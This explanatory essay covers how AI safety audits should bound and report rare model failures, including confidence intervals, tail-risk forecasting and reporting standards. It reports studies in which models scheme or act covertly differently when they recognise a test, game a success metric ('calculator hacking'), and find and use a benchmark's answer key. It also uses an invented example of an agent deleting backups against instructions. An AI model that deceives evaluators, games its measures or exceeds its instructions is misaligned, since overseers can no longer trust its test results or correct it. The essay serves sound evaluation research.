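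Some clean results are much stronger evidence than their number of runs suggests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, which uses invented rates, a team of experts would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. About 4,400 clean prompts would have the same effect if an unsafe model had the property in 0.1% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.05%. If the team would also break 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. To measure the 90% rate, an auditor would have to try the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says that developers almost never report such a rate. A campaign of 100 prompts, each adapted to the last answer, counts as one trial, not 100.

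### From a clean test to a million uses

An upper bound on the failure rate that looks low in a test can still allow many failures in use. After 520 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is 0.57%, a rate that would produce about 5,700 failures in a million uses. After 2,100 clean runs, the bound is still about 1,430 per million. An auditor would need about three million clean runs to lower it to one per million.

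A clean audit gives little assurance that a second audit of the same size would also be clean, unless the reader gives substantial prior weight to the possibility that no run would ever have the property. Under the uniform prior, after n clean runs, the probability that the next N are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 520 clean runs, the probability that another 520 are all clean is 521/1,041, or 50%. Under the more optimistic Beta(1, 99) prior, it is 54%.

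Auditors with access to a model's internals can estimate how often it fails even when ordinary samples show no failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, samples from that version and corrects for the change. Suppose the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original. If 50 of 500 samples from the altered version contained that answer, its rate there would be one in 10, and the estimate for the original would be one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would contain no such answer about 95% of the time.

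*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures cluster in certain inputs, and concentrating on those inputs reduced the number of runs needed for one model and one type of question by a factor of 156. Such methods weaken the case for Kaur's advice to give up on testing for very rare harms, because the theorem behind it assumes independent runs at the natural rate. Kaur accepts that faster ways of eliciting failures could change which harms are too rare to test for. However, the first method estimates the risk for one query at a time, so the auditor still has to know which queries to try.

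### Can clean runs predict the worst query?

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which gives more information than recording only whether one answer was harmful. This probability may be tiny without being zero. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the maximum among many more queries.

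The prediction relies on a pattern in these extreme values. If only one query in n has a probability above q, −ln(q) tends to shrink by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln(q) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 4.1, so an auditor who had seen no harmful answers could predict that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one about 1.7% of the time.

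Jones and colleagues used 100–1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of the behavior for any single query in a set of 10,000–90,000. Across all settings in their main test, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were 10%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

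For each dangerous substance, one prompt to one model had generated all of those test and deployment queries. Real users are more varied, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), but they chose that example to show a large error.

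Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast fails when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. In another of their experiments, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test set contains none, the highest scores among its ordinary prompts are little guide to the worst case. They built this experiment to make the forecast fail, and they propose a training method as the remedy, so the result on real prompts is better evidence. That result covers only one dataset and a mild kind of harm, but it shows that the original accuracy figures don't hold for every mix of prompts.

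The rule of three gives a ceiling on the average rate that is valid even when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the sample, as long as the auditor draws prompts at random from the same mix that users will send. For 44 clean prompts the ceiling is 6.6%, well above the 0.32% that attacks would add to the average if they made up 0.32% of the mix and always succeeded. The forecast of the worst query, unlike this ceiling, needs an assumption about queries that nobody has seen.

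In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared a different kind of forecast with what happened after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the measure of success, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error seems to have come mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. More runs in the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

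Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues also registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misconduct would reach about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, which left open that new kinds might occur at lower rates. The rule of three gives the same upper bound on a behavior's rate when none of 100,000 sampled runs shows it.

### Behaviour that changes outside the test

A confidence bound covers only the conditions from which the auditor sampled. Suppose the test represents 98% of actual use and nobody has tested the other 2%. After 520 clean runs, the ceiling on the overall rate is 0.98 × 0.57% + 2%, or 2.6%, because the model might fail every time in the untested part. More runs under the tested conditions can't bring the ceiling below 2%.

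Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with that of 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the test prompts don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, as AISI warned about its simulations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like real use. In the paper's worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer claims that the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25% and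 the claim is false. With the same differential, a model that never schemed in tests would scheme in 20% of real cases, and a longer test would make the zero look more convincing without correcting the error.

If a model may have recognised a test, that weakens a zero result more than an existence claim, because a forbidden action in the test refutes "never" either way. A zero result puts an upper limit on the rate in deployment only if the test was at least as likely as real use to bring out the behaviour. The test may be less likely to do so when a model has reason to hide the forbidden action from an auditor.

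The differential in the worked example is hypothetical, and Vishwarupe and colleagues reviewed published measurements rather than making new ones. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research come closer to showing a change in behaviour. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, and less frequent when they introduced such reasoning. These experiments took place in test scenarios, so they don't show how often the model acts covertly in real use.

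An average over both kinds of context hides the difference between them, just as an average success rate hides variation between tasks. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore recommend running the same tasks in both contexts and comparing the rates. If nobody can construct a realistic version of a task, they treat its rate in deployment as unknown.

The simulation by Williams and colleagues makes tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. As a result, models took it for a test about as rarely as they took real traffic for one. It left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts and use through OpenAI's API. If no sampled run in this simulation had the property, that would set an upper bound on the property's rate in the ChatGPT conversations the simulation represents, provided that the simulated tools behave like the real ones. It would not set an upper bound on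 the rate when a company runs the same model as an agent on its own systems.

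## What must an audit report state for its claims to be interpretable?

A reader who learns only that "no run had the property" can't tell whether the auditor made ten runs or 2,100, or whether those runs resembled the use the reader has in mind. "At least one run had it" and "run 17 had it" omit similar information. How much any of these sentences should change the reader's probabilities depends on facts that only the auditor knows.

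A field in a report is therefore necessary if two audits could print the same sentence, differ only in that field, and justify different conclusions. By this test, a report needs ten fields:

| What the report must state | Misreading that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Which runs make up the set, and how the auditor drew the tasks | Taking the failure rate on specially chosen tasks for the rate in ordinary use |
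| Unit of count | Reading 19 actions in 122 runs as 19 bad runs |
| Numerator and denominator | Guessing a rate from "at least one", which fits any count from 1 to 100 |
| Tries per task, and the rule for combining them | Comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try |
| Stopping rule | Averaging "one failure in 17" from a search that stopped there with results from planned numbers of runs |
| Exclusions | Taking the success rate among the remaining runs for the overall success rate |
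| How the auditor chose any run that the report names or prints | Taking a run that the auditor searched for as one fixed in advance |
| Grader error | Taking every flagged run as positive and every unflagged run as negative |
| Interval, and the quantity it covers | Finding ten clean runs as reassuring as 2,100 |
| Conditions covered | Applying the result to settings that nobody tested |

Even a correct denominator can mislead if it includes runs in which the property could not have occurred. Suppose the forbidden action in the 100-run log was deleting customer records, and the agent failed to log in to the database in 60 of the runs. "One run in 100" is still true, but the rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, among the runs in which the agent could have deleted anything. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, dealt with this problem in a simulated decision system, where a faulty component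 leaves no trace if the system never uses it. They planned to check 72 combinations of component and demand level. Only 55 had enough fault-free data to serve as a reference, and one of those later lacked the data for a comparison, which left 54. They recommend publishing the count at each stage and the rule used to get from each count to the next.

A report that states the number of tries per task must also give the results for each task. NIST tested models on two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and one about logical fallacies, and the models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table questions, a model's answers to any one question were more consistent than on the fallacy questions, but its performance varied more from question to question. After a failed first try, a second try is therefore more likely to succeed on a fallacy question than on a table question, even though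 the two averages are about the same.

A report should state which accuracy an interval estimates, because the same results can support several intervals. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions but not across the wider population of similar questions. The common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives an interval that is valid for the wider population but too wide for the fixed questions.

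An audit report must state two error rates for its grader, one for false flags and one for missed positives. Auditors may instead report how often the grader agrees with human reviewers, which can hide serious errors if the property is rare. For example, if a model's true rate is 0.1%, the grader that flags 90% of positive runs and 0.1% of negative ones will miss 100 positives and raise 999 false flags in a million runs. It is right about 99.9% of the runs, yet more than half of its flags are false. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is only 0.62 here, which is a useful warning but doesn't show which kind of error is responsible.

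### What existing standards require

Five recent documents set out what evaluators should report or how they should analyse results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reports on whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Most criteria have a minimum version and a stricter one for full credit, and information that appears only in another document doesn't count. Audit Cards (Staufer and colleagues) focus on context, such as who the auditors were and what access they had. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing data about benchmarks, runs and models into one record.

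The other two come from public bodies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

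The table compares their main requirements and recommendations. The AI 800-3 entries follow NIST's summary. A dash means the field is not among the main items, although a detailed checklist may mention it.

| Field | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | NIST AI 800-3 | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of runs | Number of items, choice of any subset | Scope | Benchmark and subset | Fixed questions or wider population | Split between tuning and final test |
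| Unit of count | Scoring method | Definitions of key terms | Metric | Type of accuracy | Metric and aggregation |
| Numerator and denominator | Number of items, mean or maximum score | – | – | – | – |
| Tries per task | Number of runs | – | Only as part of the metric | – | Trials per item |
| Stopping rule | – | – | – | – | – |
| Exclusions | Ambiguous questions, refusals | – | – | – | Discarded settings |
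| Choice of a named run | Whether an example question is typical | – | – | – | – |
| Grader error | Agreement statistic | – | Scoring and validation | – | Check against human judgements |
| Interval | Yes, with confidence level | – | – | Yes, matched to the quantity | Yes |
| Conditions | Model version, safeguards, tools, limits | Access and scope | Sampling and prompt settings | – | Version, provider, settings, safeguards |

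None of the five lists the stopping rule among its main items or requires auditors to explain how they chose the runs they quote. STREAM comes closest, since a report earns full credit only if it says whether its example question is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. But the example also includes an answer, and an auditor could pair a typical question with the most alarming answer out of a hundred. STREAM's own illustration labels its answer "high-scoring", which helps but doesn't tell the reader how many answers the auditor had to choose from.

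STREAM also allows a report to give a model's maximum score, which is reasonable because one dangerous answer may matter more than the average. A maximum is a kind of at-least-one result, so it tends to rise with the number of runs. But STREAM requires a report to state the number of runs only for full credit, so a report could meet the minimum with a maximum score that the reader can't interpret.

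For automated graders, McCaslin and colleagues offer a sample text in which experts check a random 10% of the answers, 192 out of 1,920. This works well when correct answers are common. But if a property occurs in 0.1% of runs, a random sample of 192 has only a 17% chance (1 − 0.999^192) of containing a positive run. The International Network's advice to check a representative sample has the same weakness. For rare properties, people should check every flagged run and a sample of unflagged runs, and the report should give the two results separately.

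Another of the International Network's recommendations makes results more trustworthy but less precise. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a test works well, and the network advises them to report results only on items they did not use for this. It suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test as a starting point, but says the absolute numbers matter more. If an auditor has 100 tasks and keeps 25, a clean result puts the 95% upper bound at 11.3% instead of 2.95%. Reporting "100 tasks" without the split would make the result look almost four times as strong as it is.

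Much of what is missing from the table is outside the documents' scope. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological capability, and NIST's summary covers accuracy on benchmarks. The International Network excludes tests of agents, tests of propensity, adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results. An audit that counts how often an agent takes a forbidden action tests an agent's propensity, so two of these exclusions apply to it. Selection also matters less for a benchmark score, which summarises every question, than for an incident found in a log.

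Other guidance is similar. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a further draft, AI 800-2, which is voluntary. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying a result beyond its intended scope. Canada's innovation department, ISED, has published principles for all kinds of evaluators. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes them as consistent with the NIST draft and the International Network's document, and allows for differences in what developers, outside testers and government agencies disclose.

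Regulators have done little to fill the gaps. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most lack guidance on rigorous reporting. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. These requirements concern the quality of the test, so an auditor could meet all of them and still write "at least one run had the property" without stating how many runs there were.

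### How much do published reports contain?

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Integrity covers how the auditors were selected and who paid them. Only three of the 20 reports included any information about it, and each scored 1.

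Integrity, which is not one of the ten fields, affects the selection rule at an earlier stage. If a developer commissions five audits and publishes only the most favourable one, it has selected among whole logs, and readers could not detect this from any field in the published report. They need to know who could have stopped publication and whether the developer commissioned other audits.

Reuel and colleagues measured reporting on a much larger scale, with a tool that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one of the details they consider necessary to reproduce a result. In pairs of reports on the same result, developers reported 0.0% of these details and third parties reported 16.6%. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete.

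The 96.5% is the share of combinations that lack at least one detail, so it is a poor guide to how many details are missing. If the minimum consisted of five details and each was present 51% of the time independently of the others, 1 − 0.51^5, or 96.5%, of the combinations would lack at least one. The figure could also be 96.5% if almost every combination lacked all five. The comparison of developers with third parties suggests that the second case is closer to the truth. Some details may also be missing because nobody entered them in the community database that the tool reads, rather than because the original report omitted them.

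A report can easily be inconsistent about its denominator. The paper's abstract puts the data set at 101,843 results, and its introduction puts it at 101,955. The difference is only 0.1% and changes none of the conclusions, but a reader can't tell which total the percentages are based on.

Missing details would matter less if several organisations tested each model, because readers could compare their results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the model, the test or chance.

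### Tying the conclusion to the evidence

An auditor can fill in every field and still write a conclusion that claims more than they support. Vishwarupe and colleagues try to prevent this with a restricted claim report, which shows the original claim next to a corrected one, with the reason for the change. The auditor first quotes the claim word for word and identifies its logical form. The claim may be an existence claim, a bound, a claim about how common a behaviour is in real use, or a claim that the rate is on the safe side of a threshold.

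The status of a claim depends on its form and on how the behaviour's rate in the test compares with its rate under more realistic conditions. A claim that the behaviour occurred in the test stands whatever the comparison shows. A claim about how common the behaviour is in real use becomes weaker if the rates differ. The auditor withdraws a threshold claim if the difference would move the rate past the threshold. Claims that depend on the comparison remain undetermined if the auditor can't make it.

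Vishwarupe and colleagues apply this to BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark its questions came from, then found and used the answer key. The original claim was that the model could do web research at the level of its score. The restricted claim is that it reached this score under the test conditions, and that its ability with ordinary research requests is unknown until someone repeats the tasks as ordinary requests. This example and the others in the paper rely on published accounts, so nobody has yet shown that an outside auditor could complete the whole procedure at a reasonable cost.

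An audit report must include at least the sample sizes, intervals, uncertainty in the grading, number of queries available to the auditor, and any excluded cases. The auditor must also fix thresholds in advance. These requirements cover exclusions more directly than the five standards do. The procedure corrects only for a change of conditions. It leaves the claim "at least one run had the property" unchanged whether the auditor made ten runs or a million, so the report still needs the other items.

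The "claim-safe" protocol of Zhu and Chang restricts conclusions through a ledger that the evaluators write before the test. The ledger lists each question, the answers the test may give and an inference readers must not draw. The protocol gives no overall pass or fail. If the data can't support a comparison, the evaluators report an abstention as a result instead of dropping the case.

One question in Zhu and Chang's ledger was how often the method would report a fault in a component that had none. Their simulated system had 24 components, of which 20 had enough data, and the method raised no false alarms on those 20. They report the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, rather than a rate of zero. They had decided beforehand to accept a limit of up to 20%. A single false alarm would have raised the limit to 21.6%, and the method would have failed.

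The choice of unit made a large difference. The same 20 components appeared at up to three levels of demand, which gave 54 combinations, also without a false alarm. Treating these as independent would lower the limit to 5.4%. Zhu and Chang report that figure as a description but base their decision on components, because results for one component at different levels of demand are related. They also don't count their 3.5 million simulated episodes as independent trials.

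The ledger also guards against pooling unlike cases. A separate detector was meant to raise an alarm when demand had moved away from a reference level. Among 45 data sets without a planted fault, it raised no alarm in the 15 at that level and raised one in 29 of the 30 at other levels, which is roughly what it should have done. Pooling all 45 would make this look like a false-alarm rate of 64%.

The official result for the 20 components is "SAFETY CONFIRMED", a weak label in an otherwise careful design. Under the 20% rule, 14 components without a false alarm would have received the same label. The ledger does include the caveat that the label doesn't guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, but readers are more likely to repeat the label than the caveat. Zhu and Chang warn that a passed safety check may create false assurance. "No false alarms in 20 components; upper limit 13.9%" is only slightly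 longer and much harder to misread. They also point out that their thresholds should not be copied, because their test system is far simpler than a language model.

### How financial auditors fix their wording

Financial auditors have long used standard sentences for different strengths of evidence. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, for example that a company's emissions figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion in a negative form, saying that nothing has come to their attention that suggests a material misstatement.

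The negative form resembles a zero result, and on its own it doesn't show how hard anyone looked. "Nothing came to our attention" can be true after a thorough search or a glance. ISAE 3000 therefore also requires a summary of the work behind the conclusion. A limited assurance report must say that the practitioner did less work than reasonable assurance requires and obtained substantially less assurance.

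An AI auditor could adopt this practice. The report of a clean audit would always use the negative form, such as "we found no forbidden action in 520 runs", and never "the model does not take forbidden actions". The two assurance levels are less useful, because ISAE 3000 attaches no probability to either. An AI auditor who makes independent runs can usually calculate an upper bound on the rate of forbidden actions, and "at most 0.57% under these conditions, with 95% confidence" tells the reader more than "limited assurance".

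ISA 530, the international standard on sampling in financial audits, contains more specific rules. If an auditor selects an item to test whether a company followed its own controls, but can't examine it or use a suitable alternative procedure, the item counts as a failure of the control. Suppose three transcripts in the 100-run log were unreadable, and run 17 was the only positive among the other 97. Under this rule the auditor would report four positives in 100, whereas dropping the unreadable transcripts would give one in 97. An AI auditor could report both figures, since the true number of positives must be between one and four.

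The standard also requires auditors to do extra work before dismissing an error as an anomaly. They must be highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest of the population. A developer who calls run 17 a one-off glitch should meet the same demand, for instance by finding the cause, removing it and repeating the test. The other 99 clean runs don't show that run 17 was a glitch, because a model with a steady error rate of 1% often produces exactly one such run in 100.

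The comparison with financial audits has limits. A financial auditor samples from a list of existing transactions and could in principle examine them all. An auditor of an AI model has no list of the runs that users will start next year, and a new prompt or tool can change the rate of forbidden actions. A model, unlike an invoice, may also behave differently during an audit. And accounting rules define a misstatement in far more detail than any shared rule defines a forbidden action.

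Financial audit reports also rarely print sample sizes. Auditors keep those in their working papers, and readers rely on licensing, inspections and legal liability to keep auditors honest. AI auditing has no comparable system yet, and Staufer and colleagues found that most reports give little detail even about who the auditors were. Until that changes, AI auditors have more reason than accountants to publish their sample sizes.

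### Objections to fuller reporting

The most common objection to detailed reporting is the work it takes. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write their model reports on tight commercial schedules, and Reuel and colleagues observe that manual checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have not widely adopted them. To reduce the work, McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template with STREAM, and they found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards draw on data others have already published, which saves work but can't recover what nobody wrote down. An auditor's reason for stopping after run 100, or for choosing to print run 17, is usually lost unless the auditor records it.

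The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. The calculations suggest that they should start by reporting the denominator, the stopping rule, the exclusions and how the named run was chosen, all of which they already know. Under a uniform prior, adding the other 99 results to "run 17 had it" takes one line and lowers the estimated rate from 0.667 to 0.020. Measuring grader error and making enough runs for a narrow interval take more resources, and an auditor who lacks the resources can write "not measured". Some claims also need fewer fields. For example, one verified run is enough to refute "never" if the developer's promise covers the run's conditions.

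Security is a more serious concern for some fields. A full description of a test for biological weapons could help someone build one, and publishing test questions lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. Vishwarupe and colleagues say developers can also train a model to suppress the signs that a published detection method relies on. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement for the report. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting such details.

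Both solutions work better for some fields than for others. Counts, stopping rules and intervals seldom reveal anything dangerous, so security is rarely a reason to leave them out. The tasks and exact conditions are often sensitive, so for these the reader has to trust the independent body. That body should state which fields it checked, because "An independent institute reviewed our evaluation" would be true even if the institute had read only the summary.

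The third objection is that more numbers can create false precision. An interval of 0.03% to 5.4% reflects only random variation among runs of one task. It doesn't account for a badly defined property, a mistaken grader or a change in conditions, any of which could matter more. A complete report can also describe a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations are highly flawed, as long as readers have the information to notice the flaws.

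This is a good argument against printing an interval alone, but it does little to justify omitting the interval. An auditor who instead writes that a model "rarely" misbehaves has the same uncertainties and also hides the sampling error. It is better to state next to the interval which uncertainties it excludes, even if nobody can quantify them. This qualification should be in the same paragraph as the result, because people who quote a result often omit the limitations section.

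### The 100-run log as one statement

The example below turns the log into a complete statement, with an invented task, settings and checks. The 95% interval comes from the exact binomial method. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of one or more positives in 100 runs is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the probability of one or none is 2.5%.

> One of 100 runs deleted a backup file against instructions (1%; 95% confidence interval 0.03% to 5.4%). We tested version 2.1 of the model on a single task, freeing disk space on a simulated company server without touching the backups. We chose this task because it gives the model an opportunity to break the rule, so it does not represent ordinary use. We fixed the number of runs at 100 before we began and used the developer's default settings, the standard safeguards and no internet access. Each run started from a fresh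 copy of the server, and the agent had access to the backups in every run. All 100 runs finished, we excluded none, and we made no other runs of this task. We counted a run as positive if it deleted at least one backup file. The only positive run was number 17. A program compared the backups before and after each run. Two people who did not know the program's results then inspected every run and found no false flags or missed deletions. The interval assumes that the runs were independent and applies only to further runs of this task with this version and these settings. It does not cover real servers or account for the possibility that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The developer paid for this audit and saw the report before publication, but had no right to change or block it.
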